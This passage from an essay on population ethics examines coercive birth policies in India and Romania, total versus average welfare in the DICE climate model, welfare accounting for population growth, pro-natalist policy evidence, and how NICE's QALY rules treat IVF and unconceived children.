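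The absence of effective side constraints is the explanation that best fits both cases. India had used sterilisation targets and payments for about ten years before 1976 without anything on the scale of the Emergency campaign. The new elements were harsh penalties for officials and the loss of institutions that might have protected the public. Poverty already limited free choice under the earlier programme, since more poor men accepted the operation when payments were high or harvests were bad. But operations more than tripled in one year once officials could use threats with little risk to themselves. In Romania, a ban on forcing women to continue pregnancies would have ruled out Decree 770, whatever the decree's effect on the birth rate, while still allowing the government to offer allowances.

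A constraint on coercion, such as those now found in international law on reproductive rights, has to bind the people who carry out a policy as well as those who write it. India's central government never made sterilisation compulsory by national law, and officially its employees only "motivated" people to accept it, but men in Uttawar were sterilised by force. Sterilisation targets remained in place after the Emergency, until 1996. After 1977 politicians were wary of angering men again, and most of the operations were performed on women.

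## Climate models that count people or average them

Economists who model climate policy usually take future births as given, whereas India's and Romania's governments set out to change how many people were born. The economists still have to decide how much weight to give future people. The cost of cutting emissions falls mostly on people alive now, while most of the benefit goes to people not yet born. Changing how a model counts future people can therefore nearly double the recommended carbon price, though it can also leave the price almost unchanged.

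### How DICE arrives at a carbon price

The best-known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model. Its creator, the American economist William Nordhaus, won the 2018 Nobel prize in economics partly for this work. DICE treats the world as a single economy, in which output causes emissions, emissions cause warming, and warming destroys a share of later output. A carbon price makes it worthwhile to cut emissions. Cutting them costs money soon and prevents damage later. The program compares paths for the price over 300 years and picks the one with the highest score.

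The score comes from a social welfare function. Scovronick, Budolfson and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of population growth and population ethics on climate change mitigation policy*, ran DICE with two versions:

Total: *W* = Σ *L*ₜ · *u*(*c*ₜ) / (1 + *ρ*)ᵗ

Average: *W* = Σ *u*(*c*ₜ) / (1 + *ρ*)ᵗ

Here *L*ₜ is the number of people alive at time *t*, *c*ₜ is their average consumption, and *u* converts consumption into welfare. If one person consumes twice as much as another, an extra dollar adds a little over a third as much to the richer person's welfare. The rate *ρ*, set at 1.5 per cent a year, discounts welfare simply because it comes later. The formulas differ only in *L*ₜ. The total version is standard, and every leading model that searches for the best policy uses it.

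In theory, the best carbon price equals the social cost of carbon, which is the damage, in today's dollars, from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. American agencies used this figure to weigh the benefits of regulations until 2025, when President Trump ordered them to stop considering it (Kemp and Van Doren 2025, *How Should We Value the Future?*). An agency that doesn't replace the figure treats the damage as zero.

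### Why more people mean a higher price

Scovronick and colleagues used the United Nations' high and low population projections from 2015, which assume half a child more or less per woman than the central projection. Under the total objective, the carbon price was 85 per cent higher on the high path than on the low one in 2025, and 120 per cent higher in 2050. Under the average objective, the 2025 difference was only 5 per cent.

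Population affects the price in two ways. First, more people produce more and so emit more, which raises the price under both objectives. But a change in birth rates takes decades to make much difference to emissions. Second, only the total objective includes the weight *L*ₜ. Suppose a tonne of emissions avoided today spares everyone alive in 2100 the same small loss. With 16 billion people instead of 8 billion, the total benefit doubles, but the benefit per person stays the same. The total objective therefore justifies spending more on prevention now, before any of the additional people have emitted anything.

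Scovronick and colleagues ran DICE with one population producing the emissions and another in the welfare formula, to separate population's two effects on the carbon price. In the early decades, the price closely followed the population in the welfare formula. After about a century, the population producing the emissions mattered more.

The weighting channel works like a lower discount rate. At 1.5 per cent a year, welfare a century from now counts for about 23 per cent of welfare today. If the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, there will be about 1.65 times as many people in a century, so the total objective gives that generation's average welfare a weight of about 37 per cent. In DICE, switching from the low population path to the high one changed the price about as much as cutting *ρ* from 1.5 to 0.1 per cent, and economists have argued for years about discount rates in that range.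 The weight given to population size deserves as much attention as any of the value judgements that Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters set out in their review of 515 studies of the social cost of carbon, which include how to treat risk, time, inequality and the loss of human lives.

The effect reverses when a population shrinks. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), a paper on extinction risk, uses a formula with a parameter that ranges from the average objective to the total one. Moving the parameter towards the total lowers the effective discount rate if the population is growing and raises it if the population is shrinking. Scovronick and colleagues found a similar result in their most extreme scenario, in which fertility falls to 1.5 children per woman worldwide. Under the total objective, eliminating emissions completely was never worthwhile, because so few people would be left to benefit.

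On the larger population paths, the best policy allowed less warming because its higher carbon price brought emissions to zero sooner. Budolfson and co-authors, in the *World Bank Economic Review*, estimate that the temperature under the best policy differs by about 0.75°C between the UN's high and low population paths. An earlier study using the 1994 version of DICE found the opposite, but that version contained a mistake, which Nordhaus has since acknowledged, that made ending emissions completely too expensive ever to be worthwhile. If governments fail to raise the carbon price, however, a larger population will mean more warming.

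Most of the effect on the carbon price comes from poor countries. In a version of the model with separate regions, the 2025 price fell by 10.9 per cent when only sub-Saharan Africa followed the low population path, and by 0.4 per cent when only the United States did. Regional models often include Negishi weights, which economists introduced so that the models' optimal policies would not include transfers from rich regions to poor ones. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) finds that faster population growth in the global South raises the carbon price calculated without these weights relative to the price calculated with them. Faster economic growth there would probably have the opposite effect.

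### Which average?

The gap between 85 and 5 per cent comes from one particular way of averaging, not from a general conflict between the total view and the average view. Each run of DICE has a fixed population path, and with a fixed population the two views should rank every policy the same way. The results differ because Scovronick and colleagues average within each period and then add up the periods. A person who lives in a century with 16 billion people therefore counts half as much as one who lives in a century with 8 billion. It is hard to see why anybody should matter less for having more contemporaries.

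Partha Dasgupta describes another version, which divides all discounted welfare by the discounted number of people who will ever live. When the population path is fixed, this version gives the same best carbon price as the total objective. A third version would include everyone who has ever lived. Jeff McMahan objected in 1981 that, under that version, whether to have a child would depend partly on how well off people were in the Stone Age.

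An averagist can therefore accept the higher carbon price. The two views conflict much more seriously when policy can change population size.

### Cheaper climate policy and a smaller population

Many researchers recommend slower population growth as a way to limit climate change. Scovronick and colleagues estimated the savings if warming had to stay below 2°C. Under the total objective, following the UN's low population projection instead of its central one would save about $30 billion in 2020 and $157 billion in 2050. For comparison, they cite funding shortfalls of about $5 billion a year for contraception in developing countries and $40 billion for schooling in poorer countries. Both programmes would be voluntary, and either could lower fertility.

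Under the average objective, the savings are almost zero at first and appear only in the more distant future. Emissions pressure is the same under both objectives, so the early savings under the total objective must come from its weighting by population. Early action is worth less under that objective when there are fewer future people to protect. A totalist also has to weigh these savings against the loss of the people who would otherwise have existed.

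The next table gives each path's full score under the best climate policy available for that path, as a percentage of the central path's score.

| Objective | UN high | UN central | UN low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 192.3 | 100 | 40.4 |
| Average | 99.5 | 100 | 100.6 |

A smaller population is a slight improvement under the average objective but a disaster under the total one. Scovronick and colleagues point out that this is awkward for climate economics, because the common advice to slow population growth depends on something like an average objective, while the leading models use a total one.

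The percentages for the total objective should not be taken too literally, because they depend on the income at which *u* equals zero. In DICE this zero level is $3,775 a year, which comes from the form of the equation and not from any study of when life is worth living. It does not affect the carbon price when the population is fixed. But if it is moved to the very bottom of the income scale, the low path's score rises from 40.4 to 77.7 per cent of the central one. The ranking is much more stable, as the high path beats the low one until the zero level reaches $43,915, roughly British income per head at the time. A small shift in the zero level changed the winner in the imaginary country, but the shift has to be much larger in DICE because incomes in the model keep growing.

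### People who learn and invent

In *How population growth relates to climate change*, a commentary published alongside the 2017 study, the demographer Wolfgang Lutz (2017) called the finding important but doubted that such models are much use for real decisions. He objected that they equate welfare with income and put a higher price on a life lost in the United States than on one lost in Africa. They also represent people as passive victims and leave out education, which helps people earn more and adapt to a changing climate, and leads many women to choose smaller families.

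Lutz compares two standard scenarios for this century. In one, schooling spreads quickly and the population peaks at about 8.5 billion. In the other, schooling stalls and the population approaches 13 billion by 2100. He argues that the first is better on both the total and the average view, because the gap in average welfare is larger than the gap in numbers. For the first scenario to have the higher total welfare in 2100, its average welfare would have to be at least 50% higher. That is plausible, but Lutz gives no welfare figures. The scenarios also differ in both schooling and population size, so a totalist could credit the whole advantage to schooling and prefer a larger well-educated population.

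DICE also leaves out the ideas that people produce. *Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) adds this effect, along with the shares of children, workers and retired people. It compares two futures. In the first, the population follows the UN's central projection and then keeps shrinking. In the second, fertility in every country immediately rises to at least the replacement level, and the population eventually settles at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the second world has 6 billion more people but has warmed by only 0.08°C more (4.25°C instead of 4.17°C).

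The difference is so small because population changes slowly while emissions per person are already falling. Budolfson and colleagues show this with a formula. If emissions per person fall at a rate *d* and population grows at a rate *g*, total future emissions equal current annual emissions divided by (*d* − *g*). With *d* at 1.8 per cent and a population shrinking by 0.2 per cent a year, that is 50 years' worth of today's emissions. With a stable population it is about 56. Past emissions amount to roughly another 50 years' worth, so stopping the population decline adds only 5 or 6 per cent to the total that determines long-run warming.

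Productivity makes a bigger difference. In the larger population, it is about 3 per cent higher by 2100 and more than 10 per cent higher by 2200. Income per head is lower in the coming decades, because children consume long before they work, but eventually higher. This held in all 192 variants of the model, including some with far more severe climate damage. However, every variant includes the assumption that a larger workforce or economy generates more new ideas. The benefit from a larger working-age share of the population is also sensitive to the projections used. *A Quantitative Assessment of the Climate Benefits and Economic Costs* (Kuruc, Vyas and colleagues, 2023), an earlier draft that used older projections, put this benefit at 13 per cent in the long run, compared with about 5 per cent in the 2025 version.

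These results weaken the average objective's slight preference for a smaller population, but may not eliminate it. Budolfson and colleagues make no normative claim and do not add up the early losses and later gains. At DICE's discount rate, a gain in welfare in 2150 counts for less than a sixth of an equal gain in 2025, so the early losses could still decide the result. On the existing-people view they probably would, unless the parents' wish for children outweighed them. The total view counts the additional people as a further benefit, which the study leaves out.

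Other economists think population matters more for the climate. Gerlagh, Lupi and Galeotti (2023), in *Fertility and climate change*, built a model in which parents choose how many children to have, and found that the best policy combines a carbon price with family planning. Budolfson and colleagues reply that the study's scenarios range from 8 to 12 billion people by 2060, while the UN's 95 per cent range for that year is 9.7 to 10.7 billion. This is a strong objection, since most of the people who will be alive in 2060 have already been born. Lutz suggests in a later commentary that demographic change could contribute much more if the world overshoots 1.5°C and has to make many of its emissions cuts late.

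These disagreements depend mainly on how fast the world decarbonises. On a very pessimistic path, the larger population adds 0.47°C by 2200. Budolfson and Spears (2021) found in *Population Ethics and the Prospects for Fertility Policy as Climate Mitigation Policy* that, even with no climate policy, a large fall in fertility would lower warming only from 7.1°C to 6.4°C. If people eventually remove more carbon dioxide from the air than they emit, a larger population could end up with a cooler planet because it would have more resources for removal. In one run where removal began to exceed emissions in 2150, the larger population's extra warming disappeared after about 60 years. Kuruc (2026) concludes that sustainability depends on policy, ingenuity and public money, none of which a shrinking population helps to provide.

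### When the views agree

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has said that the choice between total and average welfare "will make a great difference to the conclusions we reach", and Broome has voiced a similar worry. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2021), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, reply that governments may already know enough to act. If the total and average views both rank complete decarbonisation first, their disagreement about how much worse the second-best option is doesn't matter.

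They also imagine a programme that improves the education and status of young women in poor countries. The women live better lives and choose to have fewer children, average welfare rises, and the reduced threat from climate change allows more good lives in the long run than the fall in fertility prevents. Every plausible view would then favour the programme. The total view would favour it only if the last assumption holds, and the 2025 study makes that assumption harder to accept. If lower fertility barely affects warming, the additional lives would have to come from some other benefit of the programme.

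Their second reply, on the repugnant conclusion, is that no real policy involves unlimited numbers of people, so a government could use the total view for every population size it might face and leave larger ones unranked. This won't persuade anyone who prefers the average view for ordinary cases. Arrhenius and colleagues also acknowledge that if the limit is very high, huge populations with poor lives can still outrank large populations with excellent ones.

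The first reply works best for the climate itself. On the most ambitious path in the 2025 study, net emissions reach zero before the two populations have diverged much, and the difference in temperature is zero to three decimal places. A government on that path can run its climate policy without knowing whether more people would be better. On slower paths, it may still need to know how much worse 95 per cent decarbonisation is than 100 per cent, for instance if it must weigh climate measures against health care or tax reform. Neither reply gives much help to a government deciding whether to encourage births, because the two objectives rank the UN's population paths in opposite orders.

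## Falling birth rates and the value of a larger population

Economists usually measure a country's progress per person, so they don't count a larger population as a gain in itself. Between 1960 and 2019, consumption per person grew sixfold in Japan and only threefold in Mexico, but Mexico's population tripled while Japan's rose by about 30 per cent. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025) recalculated such comparisons on the total view in *Population and Welfare*. Across 101 countries, consumption per person grew by an average of 2.1 per cent a year over the period, while their measure of welfare grew by 6.2 per cent.

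### Converting people into consumption

Adhami and colleagues multiply the number of people in a country by the welfare that each of them gets in a year from average consumption, *c*. They then ask how fast consumption per person would have had to grow, with a constant population, to raise total welfare by as much as it actually rose. They call the answer consumption-equivalent welfare growth, and calculate it as

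*v*(*c*) × population growth + growth in consumption per person.

The factor *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's average consumption. It is usually greater than one, because extra consumption does people less good as they get richer. If the population grows by 1 per cent and the new people live as well as everyone else, total welfare rises by 1 per cent. If 1 per cent more consumption raises each person's welfare by only 0.2 per cent, it takes 5 per cent more consumption to match the welfare added by the extra people, and the factor is 5.

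The factor is estimated from studies of how much more pay workers want for slightly more dangerous jobs. The US Environmental Protection Agency values preventing one death at $7.4 million in 2006 prices. A middle-aged American had about 40 years left to live, so each year is valued at $185,000. Dividing that by average consumption of $38,000 gives a factor of 4.87. For other times and places, Adhami and colleagues assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, which makes the factor smaller where people are poorer. In 2019 it was about 5 in the United States and just under 2 in Ethiopia. The average across countries since 1960 is 2.7.

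The table shows average growth per year from 1960 to 2019, in per cent.

| Country | Consumption per person | Population | Average factor | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | 1.8 | 2.1 | 3.4 | 8.6 |
| South Africa | 1.4 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| United States | 2.2 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
| China | 3.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 5.8 |
| Japan | 3.2 | 0.5 | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 0.2 | 4.0 | 3.7 |

For Germany, multiplying population growth of 0.2 per cent a year by the factor of 4.0 gives 0.8, and adding consumption growth of 2.9 per cent gives welfare growth of 3.7 per cent. The same calculation for Mexico gives 8.9 per cent. Adhami and colleagues report 8.6 because they multiply year by year and then take the average. On this measure Mexico moves from the 36th percentile of the 101 countries to the 88th, while China drops from about the 90th to the 45th and Germany to the 11th. Japan's welfare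 shrank by 0.3 per cent a year in the 2010s. Its population was falling by only 0.15 per cent a year, but once multiplied by the factor, that decline outweighed consumption growth of 0.4 per cent.

### What the growth figures assume

The factor measures what living people would give up to avoid dying. Adhami and colleagues assume that if someone would need nearly 5 per cent more consumption to accept a life 1 per cent shorter, they would need about the same to accept a 1 per cent chance of never having been born. Anyone who agrees with Narveson that existing is not better for a person than never existing will reject this assumption. Population growth from longer lives would still count, and it makes up about a quarter of all population growth in the 24 mostly rich countries with suitable records, and nearly three-quarters in Japan.

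The zero level, above which a life counts as worth living, matters here too. With a factor of 4.87 for the United States, the logarithmic formula puts it at about $290 a year. Halving the value of an American life would raise it to about $3,400, close to the level in DICE. The average person in 67 of the 101 countries would then count as having had a life not worth living in 1960. When Adhami and colleagues test the lower value, they avoid this result by changing the shape of the welfare curve. Average welfare growth, weighted by population, then falls from 5.9 to 4.4 per cent a year.

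A critical level would reduce the factor for every country, which would count most against those with fast-growing populations. By a rough calculation from the table, Mexico would stay ahead of Germany unless the critical level were above the welfare of someone living on about $4,000 a year.

Adhami and colleagues say they cannot make policy recommendations because their figures record population and consumption, but not how either affected the other. If Germans had had as many children as Mexicans, consumption per person might have grown more slowly because of the cost of raising them, or faster because some of those children became inventors. To judge whether Germany had too few births, an economist would need to estimate how an extra child affects everyone else through pollution, new ideas and skills. The accounts also measure welfare one year at a time and leave out how each year's births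 affect later generations.

### The case against depopulation

Two-thirds of people now live in countries with fewer than two births per woman. At 1.2 births per woman, each generation is a little over half the size of the one before, and the grandchildren's generation is about a third the size of the grandparents'. In *After the Spike* (2025), the economists Geruso and Spears argue that the world should avoid this decline. Some of their reasons concern people who will exist anyway, and others concern people who will exist only if the decline is avoided.

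People who will exist anyway benefit from living among many others because some goods have large fixed costs. A railway needs enough passengers, and a treatment for a rare disease needs enough patients. Geruso and Spears cite a study by Daron Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, who found that when the market for a type of drug grew by 1 per cent, the number of new drugs of that type rose by 4 per cent. A larger population also has more people to think of new ideas, which everyone can use without using them up. If a tenth of 10 billion people work on innovations, there are a billion innovators, twice as many as if half of 1 billion people do so.

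These benefits are spread across the world and arrive slowly. Geruso and Spears acknowledge that raising birth rates is an especially ineffective way to speed up progress in the short run, since it takes at least a generation. Immigration and automation can relieve a worker shortage much sooner, and a government that wants more inventions can fund more research.

Recent evidence suggests low birth rates have done national economies less harm than many people feared. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2026), in *Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, compared countries' birth rates in 1950 with their economic growth from 1970 to 2020. One fewer birth per 100 inhabitants was associated with about 27 per cent more output per working-age adult, and total output was no lower. Acemoglu and colleagues think a shortage of young workers led firms to adopt labour-saving technology, and they find more patents for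 such technology in countries with lower birth rates. But a country with few births could still use ideas from the rest of a growing world, so their comparison cannot show what would happen if the world's population shrank, which is what worries Geruso and Spears.

Weil (2024), in *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*, doubts that the loss of ideas matters much for today's decisions. The number of educated people in the world will keep growing for decades as schooling spreads, and training more scientists is a cheaper way to get new ideas than raising more people. A shrinking population also has fewer workers to support everyone else. Weil estimates that, with South Korea's life expectancy, consumption per person would be 7.5 per cent lower in a population shrinking by 2 per cent a year than in a constant one. Allowing for the greater needs of old people widens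 the gap to 14.5 per cent. The loss is real, but he thinks the alarm about population decline is out of proportion to it.

The other part of the case depends on the value of the additional lives. *After the Spike* counts it as a loss if billions of people who would have had good lives never exist. *The Depopulation Panic* (2026), a critical review of the book, criticises it for repeating this utilitarian reasoning instead of explaining how to persuade people to have more children. Someone who accepts the intuition of neutrality will not see a loss here, so this part of the argument is only as strong as the case against that intuition.

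In an earlier chapter, *With a Whimper*, Spears and Geruso (2023) add a concern about the far future, that a small population might not survive a disaster that a larger one could. Weil notes that many environmentalists think the opposite, that a much smaller population would give humanity a better chance of surviving. Neither side has much direct evidence.

### The case for accepting fewer births

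Many people see falling birth rates as a result of women's freedom. The campaigner Nandita Bajaj (2026), in *The most appropriate response to falling birthrates?*, argues that governments should welcome the decline, expand women's control over childbearing and adapt their economies to it. She says that paying women to have babies undermines reproductive rights and wastes money. She criticises the American scheme that puts $1,000 in a savings account for each newborn, which does little to reduce the cost of raising a child.

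Her argument from autonomy is decisive against policies like Romania's forced births, but much weaker against government-provided childcare, which gives more choice to a couple who want a second child and cannot find a nursery place. A birth bonus also leaves the choice with the parents, though a large one puts pressure on poor people, as Enke's payments for vasectomies would have done.

*The Depopulation Panic*, a review of Geruso and Spears, accuses them of contradicting themselves when they separate what humanity should do about depopulation from how many children a person should have, since individual choices add up to the global trend. But a woman can consistently believe that the world would be better with more children and that she has good reasons not to have another. Parents bear most of the burden of raising a child, while the benefits of a larger population are spread over the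 whole world.

The other main argument for fewer births is that they would reduce environmental damage. The climate argument is weak if emissions per person keep falling, as the comparison by Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues suggests. The argument is stronger for land and wildlife. Weil points out that anyone who values other species for their own sake has a reason to prefer a smaller human population. The four welfare formulas leave this reason out because, in their usual form, they count only human welfare.

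### What cash, childcare and leave do to births

A policy can raise the number of births in a year without giving anyone a larger family. If many women who would have had a second child at 33 have it at 31 instead, births rise for a few years and then fall back. Researchers therefore prefer completed fertility, the number of children women have over their lifetimes. Geruso and Spears (2026) find in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* that where completed fertility has fallen to a low level, it has not recovered.

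Childcare has the best evidence behind it. *Causal analysis of policy effects on fertility* (Hart, Bergsvik and colleagues, 2023) reviewed experiments and natural experiments in countries with low birth rates and found that more childcare raises completed fertility. Weil reports that it works best when opening hours match parents' working hours and places are available as soon as parental leave ends. *Can policies halt the fertility decline*, N-IUSSP's summary of an earlier review by some of the same researchers, also describes strong effects from large parental leave reforms.

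The evidence on cash payments is less settled. The earlier review concluded that their effects were probably temporary, but Hart and colleagues found positive effects in both the short and the long run. *Monetary Incentives Increase Fertility* (Anders, 2026), a brief for a pro-family American think tank, reports that a benefit per child worth 4 per cent of national income per head is associated with 1 per cent more births. In 17 countries that recently introduced large cash programmes, spending on families rose by about 0.7 per cent of national income and fertility rose by about 9 per cent. The second result looks much stronger than the first, perhaps because other things changed in those countries at the same time.

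Even a 9 per cent rise would take a country from 1.2 births per woman to only 1.3. Reaching 2.1 would require a 75 per cent rise. At Anders's first rate, that would mean a benefit worth three years' average income for each child, and nobody knows whether the effect would hold at that scale. Geruso and Spears note that families in basic-income experiments did not have more children, and that women who won lottery jackpots did not have substantially larger families than women who lost. They conclude that no policy has ever brought a lasting return to replacement fertility.

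Weil is more optimistic about what governments could do if they were willing to pay. Using the middle of a range of estimates from 22 studies, he calculates that the United States could have raised its fertility from 1.71 children per woman to replacement level in 2020 by paying another $5,300 a year for every child under 18. That would have cost about $387 billion a year, or half the defence budget. A country at 1.2 would need a much larger increase. The evidence supports expecting good childcare and parental leave, possibly with cash payments, to raise fertility modestly, but not to replacement level.

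### Advice to a government with 1.2 births per woman

Suppose such a government is considering three plans. It could adapt to a smaller population, for instance by raising the retirement age. It could expand childcare and parental leave, which might raise fertility to about 1.3. Or it could spend whatever it takes to reach 2.1, assuming this is possible.

An adviser using the total view would favour the most ambitious plan that works. Weil estimates that if South Korea returned to replacement fertility at once, the cost of raising the extra children would make consumption per person 8.9 per cent lower in 2043 than otherwise. With a value-of-life factor of 4, a population just over 2 per cent larger would make up for that loss. After 19 years of replacement fertility, South Korea's population would probably be more than 10 per cent larger. The adviser would also urge the government to act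 quickly because, as *Long-term population projections* (2024) shows, the size at which the world's population eventually settles depends on when fertility starts to recover. A country that stays at a fertility rate of 1.2 for one more generation before returning to replacement will have about 43 per cent fewer people in every generation after that.

The critical-level adviser would probably agree if the country is rich, since most people born there would have lives well above any moderate critical level. But each extra life would count for less, so this adviser would stop spending sooner. With a high critical level, it could advise against raising births at all.

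An adviser using the average view has to decide how much weight to give later decades. A country with a fertility rate of 1.2 would eventually shrink by a little under 2 per cent a year, so its loss per person would be close to Weil's estimate for South Korea. A return to replacement would avoid that loss, but in his simulation living standards stay lower until the 2050s. In *How Much Would Continued Low Fertility Affect the US Standard of Living?*, Weil (2026) reaches a similar result for the United States, where low fertility is likely to do little harm and a return to replacement would lower living standards for several decades. An averagist who discounts the future heavily would therefore choose childcare and adaptation. One who does not discount the future and expects more people to produce more ideas might support a larger programme.

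The push to raise fertility to 2.1 children per woman looks worst on the existing-people view, which does not count benefits to the extra children. In Weil's simulation of South Korea, anyone who will die within about 30 years is worse off if fertility rises to that level, and even people who expect to live another 40 years lose on balance once he discounts later gains. The adviser would still count benefits to parents, so it would recommend childcare and parental leave as long as they are worth their cost to present families and taxpayers.

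All four advisers could therefore support the affordable childcare and parental leave that parents want, though the critical-level adviser would do so only if the children are likely to have lives above the critical level. They would disagree about how much more the government should spend to encourage births beyond those that good services make possible. The government would still need a side constraint against coercion, whichever formula it used.

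The advisers could also agree on more immigration, at least if they count everyone's welfare. Pritchett (2026), in *Global Labor Mobility between Shrinking and Growing Labor Forces*, expects Africa to have 800 million more people of working age by 2050, while the most productive countries will have fewer native-born workers. He estimates that legal ways for workers to move between these places could produce gains worth trillions of dollars. The migrants already exist or will be born anyway, so an adviser can count their gains without placing any value on creating lives. But an adviser who averages only over the receiving country's residents might oppose the policy, because migrants who earn less than natives would lower that average even if everyone were better off.

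## Health budgets and children not yet conceived

Health services also affect how many children are born, because they pay for fertility treatment and contraception. England's health service takes advice on what to fund from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which published a new guideline on infertility, *Fertility problems*, in March 2026. For a woman of 40 whose infertility has no known cause, NICE's economists estimated that a first cycle of in vitro fertilisation (IVF) would cost about £24,000 for each unit of health gained. If they had also counted the health of the resulting child, the figure would have been nearer £1,500.

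### What a QALY measures

The unit is the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, which NICE describes as combining the length of life a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. If people rate a state of health at 0.8, a year in that state counts as 0.8. A treatment that gives someone ten more years at 0.8 gains 8 QALYs, and one that raises their quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 for ten years gains 2.

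Analysts judge a treatment's value for money by its incremental cost-effectiveness ratio, which is its extra cost divided by its extra QALYs, both compared with the best affordable alternative. In the economic model for the guideline, NICE's *Fertility prediction models and IVF access* (2026), one cycle of IVF for the 40-year-old costs £3,674 more than waiting for a natural conception and gains 0.15 QALYs on average. The unrounded figures give a ratio of £23,797 per QALY.

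NICE compares such ratios with a threshold, because money spent on one treatment can't buy health elsewhere. In 2026 the government raised the threshold for new medicines to between £25,000 and £35,000 per QALY. NICE has not yet extended the change to guidelines, so the IVF model used thresholds of £20,000 and £30,000. The model also discounted future costs and QALYs by 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, 80 years in good health are worth about 25 QALYs at birth.

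### NICE's rule for IVF

The 0.15 QALYs are all gains to the woman. NICE counted only gains to the person or couple seeking treatment, not to "as yet unconceived life", a rule it kept from its previous guideline. It assumed that having a baby adds 0.07 QALYs a year for the rest of a woman's life. That figure comes from an American study that scored infertility at 0.82, against an average of 0.89 for American women of reproductive age. The gain per cycle is small because one cycle raises this woman's chance of ever giving birth only from 19 to 28 per cent.

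The rule excludes harm to children as well as benefit. IVF produces more twins, who are more often born early, and the worst complications usually affect the baby. NICE left out complications in the baby because they would happen to someone who did not exist when treatment began. But it included the extra cost to the health service of delivering twins, about £11,000.

If the child's 25 QALYs did count, an extra 9 per cent chance of a birth would be worth 2.25 QALYs, and the ratio would fall to about £1,500. Anyone who counts the child's health should also count the cost of their health care. At £3,000 a year, this care would raise the ratio to about £4,500, still far below any threshold.

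This would have changed the advice. NICE's committee recommended one cycle for women aged 40 or 41 and none at 42. For younger women it recommended three, with up to three more to be considered. Under the new threshold for medicines, the 40-year-old in the example would qualify for four cycles, or for all six that the model covers if the child counted. About 45,700 people a year have IVF in England, according to NICE's *Resource impact summary report* (2026), and the health service pays for 24 per cent of them.

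### One budget, two rankings

A hypothetical health agency has £1 million to spend on one of three programmes. IVF costs £40,000 for each additional birth and gives each new mother 1.6 QALYs. Both figures are close to NICE's for the 40-year-old. Contraception costs £2,000 for each unintended birth it prevents, and each woman gains 0.2 QALYs. Intensive care for newborns costs £50,000 for each death it prevents. The costs of contraception and intensive care are invented. Every child who lives has 25 QALYs.

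| Programme | What £1 million achieves | QALYs, existing patients only | QALYs, including children who would be conceived |
|---|---|---|---|
| IVF | 25 more births | 40 | 665 |
| Contraception | 500 fewer births | 100 | −12,400 |
| Newborn care | 20 infants saved | 500 | 500 |

If the agency counts only existing patients, it ranks newborn care first and IVF last. Counting children who would be conceived as well moves IVF to first place and means that contraception is counted as doing enormous harm. This second method is the total view, with health used in place of welfare.

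The loss from contraception assumes that the women never have those children later. Many would, since a couple may only want to wait, but the programme's score still turns negative once five of the 500 births are permanently lost. Rethink Priorities' *Cost effectiveness analysis of Lafiya Nigeria intervention* put the cost of averting an unintended pregnancy at about $23 in early 2025. For anyone who counts unconceived children in full, a programme this cheap looks more damaging per dollar than an expensive one.

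The agency could compromise by giving potential children, including those contraception prevents, a fraction of the weight of existing ones, as Dasgupta proposed. On these figures, newborn care ranks above IVF until that weight reaches about 74 per cent, but contraception ranks above IVF only if the weight is below half of 1 per cent.

### When parents have another child

Saving an infant does not always add a person to the population, because parents who lose a child may have another. They may try again to reach the number of children they wanted, and the mother can conceive sooner because the baby's death ends breastfeeding. Where many children die, parents may also have an extra child as insurance, so when childhood becomes safer, even families that lose no children may have fewer. New births probably offset child deaths most fully where couples plan their family size and can get contraception.

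Suppose half the couples in the example would respond to an infant's death by having a child they would not otherwise have had. Saving 20 infants then means ten fewer births later. An agency that counts potential children has to subtract their 250 QALYs, which halves the value of newborn care. If every couple would have another child, the value drops almost to zero, because the programme only changes which children live. An agency that counts only existing patients records 500 QALYs in both cases.

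Few people would accept that a baby's death hardly matters if the parents can have another. A totalist can point to the parents' grief and the strain of another pregnancy, which the example leaves out. Those losses are serious, but they fall on the parents, and the baby has lost a lifetime whether or not a sibling follows. Person-affecting views explain this more easily because, on these views, a benefit to the later child does not make up for the loss to the one who died.

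The later births still matter for forecasting. An official estimating how a vaccination programme will affect school places in ten years has to allow for them, even if they have no bearing on how bad it is for a child to die.

### What published studies count

*Evaluating Cost-effectiveness of Interventions That Affect Fertility and Childbearing* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau, 2015) reviewed 108 economic studies and found that analysts had often chosen outcomes that made the treatment look better value. Even studies of the same treatment differed in whose health they counted. An earlier conference paper, *Whose QALYs Count in Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau, 2014), reported that studies of treatments meant to increase fertility tended to include the QALYs of the resulting children, while studies of treatments meant to reduce it tended to ignore them.

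If analysts did this in the imaginary agency, the IVF team would report about £1,500 per QALY and the contraception team £10,000. Both programmes would seem good value, but no single rule produces both numbers. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Brandeau also found that studies usually ignored the QALYs at stake when a treatment affected fertility only indirectly. One example is screening for chlamydia, an infection that can cause infertility.

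Other analysts avoid the problem by reporting the cost per birth. This works for comparing two methods of IVF, but not for deciding whether a health service should fund IVF or hip replacements. The problem is harder in studies of screening for thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, because some couples end a pregnancy after a positive test. A QALY calculation would have to compare a person living with the disease to a fetus that was never born, and readers might take the result as a price on that person's life. *Systematic review of economic evaluations in thalassaemia screening programmes globally* suggests that this may be why the studies it covers reported no cost-effectiveness ratios.

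Once a pregnancy exists and is expected to continue, including the child is much less controversial. *Investigating the cost‐effectiveness of three cessation interventions on a national scale* models ways to help pregnant women stop smoking. Its main result is the cost per QALY for mother and child combined, over both their lifetimes.

### The case for leaving potential children out

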